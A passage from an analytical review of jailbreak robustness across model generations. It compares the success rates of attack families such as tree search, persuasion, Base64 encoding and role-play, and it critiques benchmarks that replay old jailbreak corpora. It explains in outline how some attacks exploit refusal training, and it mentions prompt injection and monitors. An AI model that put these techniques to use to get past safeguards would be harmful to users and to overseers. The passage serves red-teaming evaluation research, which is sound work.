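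Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 in 18 of the 20 combinations of two attack families and ten types of harm. Tree search on privacy stayed the same, at six successes. Only tree search on child safety improved, with the success rate falling from 10.17% (76 successes) to 5.49% (41 successes). Opus 4.8's rate there was 18.6%, so this was the second large fall in a row.

On the same child-safety requests, persuasion succeeded once against Fable 5 and 34 times against Fable 5.1. Tree search and persuasion together succeeded 77 times against Fable 5 and 75 times against Fable 5.1. A developer who tested only with tree search would have reported that child-safety failures nearly halved, while one who tested only with persuasion would have seen a serious regression.

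Franco interprets the drop in tree search's success as a sign that targeted repairs work. That may be right, but Anthropic has not made its training for this release public, so outsiders don't know whether it made a targeted repair. If it did, the repair did not protect the same requests from a different approach, even though the two approaches are fairly similar. Both reword a request to make it sound legitimate, and a little over half of tree search's successes on each Fable model came at its first step, before the attacker had learned much from the replies.

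### Where the weak spots went

Pooling the two families that all three models faced gives these rates for each type of harm, calculated from Franco's counts:

| Type of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Content and culture | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
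| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Decision and cognitive | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate in eight of the ten rows (Franco writes that it is nine, but Opus 4.8 did slightly better on information and politics). Fable 5.1 kept most of the gains on cybersecurity, child safety and privacy, but did worse than Opus 4.8, released two versions earlier, in the other seven rows.

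The subcategories differ even more. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests, such as those for phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and software exploits (21.9%). Both Fable models are at or near zero on these. Fable 5.1's worst subcategory is psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, followed by white-collar crime at 31.7%. Fable 5's worst is misinformation, where its 21.7% is the highest rate of the three models. A company worried mainly about malware would find both Fable models a great improvement on Opus 4.8, but one running a service for vulnerable people would have good reason to stay on Fable 5.

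Mitra found a comparable shift at a second developer, Google, between generations of its Gemma models. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the share of collected attacks that drew harmful replies fell from 83.3% to 1.9% for cybercrime, but only from 79.6% to 52.8% for misinformation. These figures don't separate attacks by type, so they don't measure carry-over between attack families. They also rest on three runs per model, which sometimes disagreed widely.

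### The change of attacker

The results for Fable 5.1 have one serious weakness, because Franco tested it some months after the other two models and with a newer attacking model. A modified Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a modified Qwen3.8 with 27 billion wrote those on Fable 5.1. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from a better attacker.

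Franco gives several reasons to think that a stronger attacker cannot explain everything. One is that it should have raised the success of both attack families by about the same factor, whereas persuasion rose far more than tree search. This isn't very convincing, because a persuasion attack depends on how well the attacker writes a single message, while tree search lets a poor writer make up for bad drafts by producing more. A better writer might well help persuasion most. Franco also notes that the two attackers are similar in size and lineage, but Qwen3.8 is the later model, and a newer model can easily outperform a slightly larger old one.

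The fall in child-safety failures is better evidence, since a stronger attacker should not make its target look safer. But for tree search on Fable 5.1, the campaign that produced this fall and the only one with a different scorer, Franco also changed the model that flags replies for the panel. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the new scorer's flags, compared with 59.9% for tree search on Fable 5. That suggests the new scorer flagged replies more sparingly, in which case it probably missed some real successes. Some of the fall from 76 to 41, the only improvement in any cell, may therefore be due to the change of scorer.

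The new attacker would have to be roughly 18 times as effective as the old one to account for the whole rise in persuasion's success rate from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which is hard to believe. An attacker three times as effective would have persuaded Fable 5 only about 1.3% of the time, far below the 7.63% for Fable 5.1. The rise under tree search is much smaller, and an attacker about 1.7 times as effective would explain all of it. Fable 5 also left many more prompts unanswered than the other two models did, which accounts for much of its lead under tree search but very little of its lead under persuasion.

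Franco concludes that the direction of the change is better supported than its size. That seems right for persuasion, but for tree search even the direction is somewhat uncertain. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle this, but Franco had not done so.

### Thirteen methods on older models

Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks on an older set of models. They ran 13 methods, at least one from each of their seven attack families, on ten models released between 2023 and early 2025. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection published in 2024.

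The best later models were far more robust than the early ones. Averaged over all 13 methods, attacks succeeded 59.2% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but 16.8% on its o1-mini and 23.2% on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (The paper's text gives about 17% for both later models, which does not match its table for Claude.) But two other later models, DeepSeek-v3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, averaged about 62%, slightly worse than GPT-3.5.

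GPT-3.5 and o1-mini come from the same developer, so they are the closest thing in the table to an older and a newer generation, although o1-mini was the first small model in a new line and no direct successor. All 13 methods worked less well on o1-mini, by very different amounts. Eight of them show the range:

| Attack method | Family | GPT-3.5 | o1-mini | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | signal-guided search | 95.0% | 0.0% | 95.0 |
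| GPTFuzzer | templates | 92.5% | 9.0% | 83.5 |
| Multijail | model flaws (languages) | 68.5% | 2.0% | 66.5 |
| Flip | shuffling | 62.0% | 0.0% | 62.0 |
| PAP | strategy (persuasion) | 62.5% | 10.0% | 52.5 |
| PAIR | second language model | 67.5% | 16.5% | 51.0 |
| ActorBreaker | multi-round | 70.0% | 53.0% | 17.0 |
| ReNeLLM | strategy (disguised task) | 83.0% | 68.5% | 14.5 |

ActorBreaker, which works over several turns of conversation, and ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside an innocent-looking task, still succeeded more than half the time on o1-mini. ReNeLLM also succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7. ReNeLLM and PAP belong to the same family in this classification, but the gain against PAP was more than three times as large as the gain against ReNeLLM. So a gain against one attack may not extend to other attacks in the same family, at least when the family is as broad as "human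 strategies".

The newer models might have done well because their developers had trained them on HarmBench. Xu and colleagues checked this in two ways, first by writing new harmful requests that overlapped little with HarmBench. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, had averaged 40.2 points worse than o1-mini and Claude 3.7 on HarmBench. The gap was 36.0 points on the new requests, so the newer models kept most of their advantage.

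With the new requests, the average gain held up better than the gains against some individual attacks. PAP's success rate on o1-mini was 10% with the HarmBench requests, more than 50 points below its rate on GPT-3.5. With the new requests, it was 48% on o1-mini and 52% on GPT-3.5, a gap of only 4 points. ActorBreaker succeeded more often on o1-mini (76%) than on GPT-3.5 (68%) with the new requests. The new set seems to have had only about 50 requests, judging by the increments between success rates, so a difference of 4 or 8 points means little. PAP's rise from 10% to 48% on o1-mini is harder to dismiss as chance.

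For the other check, the researchers fine-tuned the two older models on HarmBench and attacked them again. They wanted to know whether exposure alone could make an old model as robust as a new one. The experiment also happens to be a neat test of carry-over, because the models were otherwise unchanged. Averaging the two models gives the following success rates:

| Attack method | HarmBench, before and after | New requests, before and after |
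|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 81% → 3% | 70% → 5% |
| BON (many small random edits) | 33% → 4% | 50% → 3% |
| PAP | 78% → 31% | 73% → 26% |
| PAIR | 74% → 47% | 74% → 48% |
| ActorBreaker | 77% → 59% | 79% → 64% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (a model that builds up its own strategies) | 67% → 64% | 81% → 74% |

The same training almost eliminated the success of template attacks and random edits, substantially reduced that of persuasion, and made little difference to AutoDAN-Turbo. The two columns of results are very similar, which suggests that the gains extended much more readily to new harmful requests than to new attack methods. These results come from two small models to which academics applied a quick fix, and a large developer's safety training is much more varied. Still, a developer who tested this fix only with GPTFuzzer would have greatly overestimated its protection against AutoDAN-Turbo.

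After this training, attacks on the older models still succeeded 32.1% of the time on HarmBench, compared with 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7. Xu and colleagues conclude that exposure to the benchmark helps but cannot explain all of the improvement in newer models. That is a fair conclusion for these two models, but a larger model might learn more from the same exposure, so the experiment does not establish the most that exposure could have helped other models. All of the models in the table are well behind current ones, so it records progress only up to early 2025.

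### Do other studies agree?

A few other papers from 2026 compare older and newer models by type of attack. *aiXamine* (2026), a testing platform, gives the most encouraging results. It scores models out of 100 for their resistance to PAIR, a set of direct jailbreaks, and ciphers, and higher scores are safer.

| Older and newer model | PAIR | Direct jailbreaks | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 5 → 75 | 84.2 → 98.8 | 64.9 → 96.8 |
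| Claude 3.5 → Claude 4.5 | 41 → 96 | 99.1 → 99.5 | 71.6 → 99.9 |
| Grok 3 → Grok 4 | 0 → 23 | 68.4 → 96.8 | 73.7 → 99.7 |
| Grok 4 → Grok 4.1 | 23 → 38 | 96.8 → 99.1 | 99.7 → 97.1 |

Scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the one fall was small, so gains against different attack families usually came together in these model lines. One gain did not necessarily cause another, since all three kinds of attack were already public and a developer could have worked on each separately. A model's scores can still differ widely between families. Grok 4, for example, was close to perfect against direct jailbreaks and ciphers but scored 23 against PAIR.

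GPT-4o resists some attacks far better than GPT-3.5 does, but others only slightly better. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested two attacks that rely on access to a model's internals. Attackers don't have that access to OpenAI's models, so they have to prepare the prompts on another model first. The success rate of one attack fell from 92.7% on GPT-3.5 to 4.5% on GPT-4o, and that of the other fell from 88.0% to 11.0%. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks that don't need access to a model's internals, and ran them all with the same requests and the same judge. The average success rate fell only from 78.8% on GPT-3.5 to 74.5% on GPT-4o. The two papers differ in more than their attacks, but their judging would have to differ enormously to explain why one found a gain of 88 points and the other a gain of 4.

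In Fang and colleagues' test, the average attack success rate fell to 29.5% on GPT-5.1. Six attacks, including TAP, never worked, while one worked 94% of the time. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, the success rate fell from 71.5% to 26.8% for attacks that rewrite their prompts in response to the target's replies, but rose from 45.0% to 50.9% for attacks that draw many candidate prompts and keep the best.

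Only five of the 30 attacks are sampling attacks, and two of those are versions of a single method, JAIL-CON, which succeeded 94% and 90% of the time on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 23%, so GPT-5.1 was weak against JAIL-CON rather than against sampling attacks in general. Averages for different families can also mislead. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *JailMeter* that each method leaves its own irrelevant material in the reply, which can confuse an automated judge. Such an error might move a success rate by some points, but it is unlikely to explain why one published attack fails every time on a model and another nearly always works.

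## What does a test on old jailbreak prompts show about a new model?

Writing fresh attacks for every new model is slow and expensive, so testers often replay a historical jailbreak corpus, which means sending a stored collection of jailbreak prompts from earlier years, unchanged, to the new model. If the old prompts work, the new model has a problem, but it is harder to tell why they fail. The model may be more robust, the developer may have trained it on those prompts, or the prompts may only ever have worked on the model they were written for. A replay can therefore be badly misleading. The weakest of four generations of Google's Gemma models would have looked fairly safe to anyone who tested it only with attacks developed against its predecessors.

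### Where old prompts come from

Some corpora consist of prompts that ordinary users wrote and shared. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in two open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, most of which had shared only one. People presumably share a jailbreak because it worked for them at least once, but such collections seldom include how often it failed.

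Researchers also store attacks that they generated themselves. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, set up a public repository that holds the prompt, the target model's reply and a judge's verdict for each attack. The attacks all pursue the same 100 harmful requests, a little over half of which the researchers wrote themselves. The rest come from older collections such as HarmBench. (A list of harmful requests is not in itself a corpus of jailbreaks, because it lacks the disguises that get the requests past a model's refusal training.)

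A third method, used in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), is to run existing attacks on a small set of development models and build a benchmark from a subset of the prompts that proved effective. This takes little human work, so testers can repeat it whenever the old set becomes outdated.

### Training on the test

Anyone can train a model on a public corpus, and Chao and colleagues expected developers to do so. They call fine-tuning on jailbreak prompts a promising way to make models more resistant, and hoped their repository would help. It may well have, but a model trained on a set of prompts can do well on them without getting better at resisting others.

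Their own results suggest that this had already happened with an earlier collection. They tested the most popular template from Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks in 2023. It succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open model, and on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably patched the template because it was popular. On the same version of GPT-4, an attack that adjusts its prompts by random search succeeded 78% of the time, so a test with only the template would have made the model look much safer than it was.

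Shen and colleagues saw this kind of change across three versions of GPT-3.5. They sent each version the same jailbreaks, with questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. The common jailbreaks in this table are 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups of similar prompts, and the others are 129 prompts sampled at random from smaller groups.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question | Common jailbreaks | Other jailbreaks |
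|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The November version resisted the common jailbreaks much better than the earlier version, but it was just as willing to answer the same questions when users asked them plainly. By November, a user was four times as likely to get an answer by asking plainly as by adding one of the common jailbreaks. The rate for plain questions is high because the 13 areas include legal advice, financial advice and political campaigning, which the model often helped with. The model refused even to add one and one when the request included a jailbreak that had stopped working.

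Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. If so, it seems to have reacted to the prompt's wording rather than the harm in the question. When the researchers automatically reworded the common jailbreaks, the average success rate rose again to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. Extra tries may explain some of that rise, since a prompt needed seven to ten rewordings on average to beat its original score. But an attacker can make those tries too, so the fall from 67% to 10% greatly overstated the protection against anyone willing to edit an old prompt.

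GPT-3.5 is very old, and current safeguards are probably better at recognising a reworded prompt. Still, a recent test found that some models did better against jailbreaks than against plain requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, both plainly and in jailbreak form. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% for jailbreaks, but it fell for three of the five larger models. They suggest that these models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of its content. The models may also have misinterpreted the disguised requests, or the judge may have made mistakes, and the results do not show which explanation is right.

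Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret to make it harder to train on the test. This protects the exact wording, but developers can still prepare for the techniques, which come from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The prompts are also hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's servers, because testing it sends the developer a copy.

Once every leading model refuses every prompt in a corpus, the corpus can no longer distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are alike but not near that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. AIMS's *JailbreakBench* page, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of evaluation data, lists the benchmark as saturated. That label deserves little weight because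 the entry does not define saturation and draws on the outputs that JailbreakBench released for ten test subjects. It is not evidence that today's models would resist the same methods.

Even a well-supported label would apply only to the stored prompts, as the success of random search against GPT-4 showed.

### Keeping only the hits

Testing a new model on old jailbreak prompts can make it look safer than the old model when it is no safer, even if the developer has never seen the prompts. This happens when the test includes only prompts that worked on the old model.

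Suppose a tester has 1,000 jailbreak prompts, each with a 30% chance of working every time it is sent to either the old model or the new one. The tester sends each prompt to the old model once and keeps the 300 or so that work. These prompts have a 100% success rate on the old model because the tester kept only the ones that worked. When the tester sends them to the new model, about 90 work. The success rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 30%, although the two models are equally safe. Sending the 300 prompts to the old model again would also have produced about 90 successes.

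In reality, some prompts are better than others, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts work 50% of the time and the other half 10%, so the average is still 30%. The first round keeps about 250 of the better prompts and 50 of the worse ones. On a second try with either model, about 125 + 5 = 130 of these 300 work, or 43%. In general, if *p* is a prompt's chance of working and the two models are equally safe, the expected replay rate is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. It reaches 100% only if every prompt either always works or never does.

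Models do vary in this way from one try to the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. In the main test, the model complied with none of them. When the researchers drew 100 replies to each request at an ordinary sampling setting, one of their judges, a language model, marked at least one reply as a success for half of the requests. A tester who saved those 25 requests as "successful attacks" would have a set of prompts that mostly failed on the model they came from.

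Selection also collects a judge's mistakes, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that choosing among many replies can amplify false positives. In another invented example, 50 out of 1,000 attacks really work. The judge correctly marks all 50 as successes but also marks 5% of the other 950, or about 48, as successes. Nearly half of the resulting corpus never worked on any model, and if a more careful judge then scores the replay, the new model will get credit for resisting those attacks.

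The simplest remedy is to rerun the corpus on the old model, on the same day and with the same judge, and compare the new model with that result instead of the original 100%. Another is to select prompts on separate development models, as *Jailbreak Distillation* does. If those models include neither the old model nor the new one, the prompts weren't chosen for their success against either. The comparison could still be biased if the development models resemble one of the two more than the other.

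### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra's study of Gemma avoids the crudest version of this error and compares replayed attacks with new ones on the same models. The figures here are from the paper's November 2026 revision, which counts only harmful replies as successes.

Mitra ran an automated search separately against each of four model generations. The search started from the 400 requests in HarmBench and combined them with six attack strategies, such as role-play and false claims of authority, and six ways of writing the text, five of them encodings. It kept an archive of 288 cells, each holding the highest-scoring attack found so far for that cell, even if the attack had failed. Mitra made three runs per model, each with 200 rounds of 50 attempts. He then replayed every attack in each finished archive, including the failed ones, on the other three generations.

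| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Parameters (billions) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| HarmBench requests without any search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Attacks developed against this model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| of which cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| of which chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
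| of which misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 was the generation most vulnerable to attacks developed against the model itself, and Gemma 4 was the least vulnerable. Attacks replayed from another generation worked far less often, succeeding between 1.4% and 7.9% of the time across all pairs of generations.

A fresh search succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma 3, compared with 19.0% against Gemma 2, and all three runs against Gemma 3 did better than any run against Gemma 2. But none of the archives from Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 succeeded against Gemma 3 more than 6.7% of the time on average. If Google had tested Gemma 3 before its release using only those archives, the model would have looked like a great improvement over Gemma 2.

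The way attacks are selected helps explain the large gap between replayed and fresh attacks. A run of 10,000 attempts spread over 288 cells averages about 35 attempts per cell, and the archive keeps only the best one in each. The original target therefore faces the attempt that worked best against it out of about 35, while every other model faces a single attempt selected for how well it worked on a different model.

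Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of working on any given model, regardless of whether it works on another. A tester who tries 35 attacks on one model then has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.99³⁵) of finding at least one that works. If the tester replays that attack on a second model, it has a 1% chance of working there. The failure rates would be 30% and 1% even though the two models are equally safe. Real searches build on earlier results, and what works on one Gemma model has some bearing on what works on the next, so this calculation does not model Mitra's experiment. It does show that a replay rate of a few percent can occur even when the second model is no safer than the first.

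Old jailbreak prompts can also fail on a model whose developer never patched against them. Mitra replayed attacks on Gemma 1 that had all been found by searching against later generations, and they succeeded only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time. Google could not have prepared Gemma 1 for attacks on models that did not yet exist. The attacks mostly failed because they suited a different model.

On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the replayed attacks may even have lost whatever advantage the search had given them. Gemma 3 gave harmful replies to 11.3% of the HarmBench requests without any search, but to only 4.5% to 6.7% of the attacks replayed from other generations. On Gemma 4, the figures were 4.6% without a search and 1.4% to 2.8% for replayed attacks. These comparisons are loose, since the archives contain a different mix of requests and Mitra ran the test without a search only once per model.

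Replays also ranked the generations poorly. They succeeded about as often against Gemma 3 as against Gemma 1, although Gemma 3 was much weaker against a fresh search. Gemma 4 was the hardest to attack by either method, so replays were of some use. But replayed attacks from Gemma 3 succeeded against Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, a fifth of the fresh search's success rate, and Mitra accepts that low replay rates across all generations make this weak evidence of a general gain.

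Old attacks also miss new weaknesses because the types of harm a model is most vulnerable to change between generations, and any collection of past successes is biased towards the weak spots of the models it came from. The share of final misinformation attacks that worked rose from 7.4% in Gemma 1 to 79.6% in Gemma 3. An archive from Gemma 1 has many working cybercrime attacks but very few working misinformation attacks, so it is a poor way to discover that Gemma 3 is more vulnerable to misinformation attacks.

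The results also depend on the choice of old model. Mitra compared the cells in which each of the three replayed archives succeeded against Gemma 3. For any two archives, both succeeded in only 20% to 35% of the cells in which at least one did. Three testers, each using a different archive, would therefore have reported largely different weaknesses in the same model.

The individual percentages are unreliable. On copyright, for instance, the three runs against Gemma 4 had success rates of 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%. A small model acted as the judge, and a larger one agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts in a sample. The generations also differ in size, and the last two can process images, so the reason for Gemma 3's weakness remains unknown outside Google. These problems cast more doubt on the ranking of the generations than on the gap between fresh and replayed attacks, because in every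 generation the average success rate for fresh attacks was more than twice the highest rate for replayed ones.

### Jailbreak archaeology

Failure First, a small independent project, has tried to test old attacks on recent models more directly. Its *Jailbreak Archaeology* dataset contains 64 scenarios from six periods between 2022 and 2026. In the earliest, the user asks the model to adopt a persona without rules. Later groups use ciphers, long runs of harmful examples, false claims of authority and gradual escalation, and the latest are designed to manipulate the reasoning a model does before it answers.

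Failure First's *Capability Does Not Imply Safety* (2026) reports that three leading models resisted almost every scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the 64, a coding version of GPT-5.2 with none of the 62 that produced a valid result, and Gemini 3 Flash with one of 63. The project suspects that Gemini's one failure was an error in the test. The results fit Franco's finding that static disguises almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, though tree search still worked on both.

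Near-zero attack success rates do not mean that the models had learned to refuse. Failure First reports in a blog post that Anthropic's filters stopped 18 of the 64 prompts, including 10 of the 12 ciphers, before they reached Claude. The project also condensed the gradual-escalation attacks into single messages, which removed the slow buildup that makes them work. A model that refuses such a message may still comply over a long conversation.

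In February 2026, the project withdrew its most dramatic figure, an 85.7% success rate for attacks on the reasoning of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. The figure came from six successes in seven attempts, and the project had used it to argue that larger models could be more vulnerable than small ones. It was wrong because the project's classifier, which searched for keywords, had labeled replies harmful because of their helpful style. The prompts combined an elaborate innocent question with a harmful request, and the models had typically answered only the innocent question.

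Failure First then tested eight models of very different sizes, with 20 to 25 attempts on each, and checked whether the replies contained usable harmful content. The success rates ranged from 4% to 17%, with no significant relationship to size. Keyword scoring had been even less accurate on GPT-5.2, where it gave a success rate of 75% and a judge model gave 0%.

To its credit, the project published the correction prominently, but it has not updated some of its conclusions. The report still describes its theory that mid-sized models are the most dangerous as "directionally supported", and the dataset's page still lists the greater vulnerability of larger models as a key finding. Without the withdrawn figure, little evidence supports either claim. The result for the only other large open-weight model in the original comparison came from a single reply.

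A more basic limit is that the study compares models of different sizes from different companies and includes no earlier version of Claude, GPT or Gemini. It therefore cannot show whether GPT-5.2's perfect score is an improvement on its predecessors.

### What an old corpus is good for

A corpus of old jailbreak prompts that current models resist can still show when a new model has become worse. Software engineers use regression tests in the same way, to check after each update that old faults have not returned. If a prompt reliably failed on the last model and reliably works on the new one, the tester has found a real decline and knows exactly where it is. The test takes few resources to run, and because the prompts stay the same, a change in the attacker cannot distort the comparison, as it may have done in Franco's results for Fable 5.1.

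The test can detect a decline in safety only if the corpus includes prompts that failed on the old model. If it contains only past successes, the old model starts with a 100% attack success rate, and the new one can only match it or do better. Testers also need to compare the models prompt by prompt, with several tries for each. If 40 prompts out of 1,000 work on the old model and 40 work on the new one, the totals match, but they might be 40 different prompts, which would mean the developer had fixed 40 vulnerabilities and introduced 40 others.

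Testing a new model on old jailbreak prompts also measures how well it resists people who copy them. Many would-be attackers have neither the skill nor the patience to develop a jailbreak, and effective ones can stay available for a long time. The oldest of the five most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues identified had been online for more than 240 days. A new model that resists every jailbreak on the forums is safer against these attackers, even if its developer achieved that by training on those jailbreaks.

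Replaying old jailbreak prompts gives only a lower bound on the danger from attackers who write new ones. Chao and colleagues make this point about defences that developers put around a model. They took attacks that had succeeded against unprotected models and sent them unchanged to the same models behind a defence. On GPT-3.5, the success rate of the random-search attack fell from 93% to 4% behind SmoothLLM, which checks several slightly scrambled copies of each prompt. The 4% is a lower bound because nobody had adapted the attack to the defence.

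If a developer reports that a new model has an attack success rate of 0% on a public corpus of old jailbreak prompts, that is good evidence that copying those prompts no longer works. To show that the new model is also harder to break with new prompts, the developer would have to search for new jailbreaks on both the old and new models, with the same effort and the same judge.

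## Why might a gain stop at the attacks it was trained on?

A developer that trains a model to refuse a set of jailbreaks wants it to learn to recognise harmful requests, but the model may learn to recognise only those jailbreaks. Experiments have found both outcomes, and many in between. A gain tends to carry over when a new attack contains the features the model learned to recognise, which is hard to predict from the name of the attack family.

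### Two weaknesses of refusal training

Most explanations go back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested 30 jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and proposed two reasons why refusal training fails.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one possible reason mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a huge and varied set of texts, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It therefore understands many kinds of input that it has never been trained to refuse. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Large models learn Base64 from their training text and can follow a request written in it, but their refusal training probably contained nothing so unusual.

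The other reason is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. For instance, a prompt can combine a harmful request with harmless-looking rules about the form of the reply that are hard to follow in a refusal. The model then has to either break the rules or answer the request.

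The two weaknesses need different fixes. Examples of refusals in Base64 could fill a gap in the training data, but more examples don't remove a conflict between goals, so the developer has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. It can also shift towards helpfulness, which would be consistent with the rise in successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, but outsiders don't know whether Anthropic did this.

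To check that conflicting instructions caused the attacks to succeed, Wei and colleagues altered the instructions. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 8 of 32 requests when the rules discouraged refusals, and to none when the researchers reversed those rules. An attack that dictated the opening words of the reply succeeded 7 times, but only twice when the prescribed opening was a plain greeting. The second comparison is weak on its own because it includes so few successes, but it supports the same conclusion.

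The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing models. These are the success rates for some of the attacks, each tried on the same 32 requests:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play (AIM) | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Role-play ("developer mode", with a rant) | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Role-play ("developer mode", second version) | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Restriction on writing style | 69% | 22% | 25% |
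| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |

GPT-4 resisted role-play and the style restriction better than GPT-3.5 did, but it was much more vulnerable to Base64. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't read encoded requests, and 91% of its replies to them were neither refusals nor relevant answers. Its attack success rate was low for that reason, not because it had learned to refuse. GPT-4 was more capable, so it lost that protection.

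Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks much better than some other kinds, as one would expect if its developer had concentrated on role-play. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and conclude that such targeted training is not enough. They write that every role-play attack failed, although their table gives one a 9% success rate. Burying the request among unrelated ones worked 47% of the time, and one combination of techniques worked 84% of the time. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

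Claude also refused a harmless question inside the same role-play prompts. It seems to have reacted to the style of the prompt, much as the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did when it refused to add one and one. Wei and colleagues did not test an earlier version of Claude, so they could not measure a gain, and they had no access to any of the three models' training. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two weaknesses as a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood".

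### When a new model can do more

If mismatched generalisation is the right explanation, each new ability can open a gap in older safety training. Wei and colleagues expected more of these gaps to appear. GPT-4 could not reliably read ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but they suggested that GPT-5 might, which would give attackers another way to disguise harmful requests.

The prediction about abilities was reasonable, but GPT-5's ability to read more ciphers did not make it easier to attack with them. On the aiXamine platform, it resisted cipher attacks much better than GPT-4o did. These attacks had been well known for years by then, and developers had plenty of time to train against them or add filters. Developers can close a known gap, so the hypothesis is most useful for predicting failures on kinds of input they have not yet thought about.

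One possible reason is that new models may accept longer inputs. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, cite earlier work in which attackers jailbroke leading models by filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. The attack worked better as the prompt grew longer. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues added a few example exchanges to their jailbreaks, including a jailbroken reply made the models more likely to refuse. The two results come from different models and attacks, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest how a technique that fails in a short prompt might work once a new model accepts very long ones. Howe and colleagues add that nobody had separated the effect of more bad examples from the possibility that models built for long inputs are more vulnerable.

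A safety gain may also fail to carry over to requests made through images. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks on models that accept images as well as text, attributes attacks on both kinds of model to the same two weaknesses. This is plausible because a model can learn to read a request in a picture without learning to refuse it. Gemma 3's high attack success rate coincided with the arrival of image input, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the hardest of the four generations to attack.

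A model that uses tools to read web pages and files takes in text from people other than its user. Training it to refuse users' harmful requests may not prepare it for instructions hidden in a document, so a drop in successful jailbreaks by users is weak evidence of a drop in successful prompt injections.

A new ability can also let a model understand text that its monitor cannot, such as the encoded conversation in the UK AI Security Institute's example. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity.

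### Changing what the training contains

Comparisons between commercial models can't isolate the effect of training, because so much else changes between releases. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*. They searched real conversations between users and chatbots, found about 105,000 instances of jailbreak tactics, and grouped them into 5,700 clusters. They then had language models apply random selections of these tactics to harmful requests.

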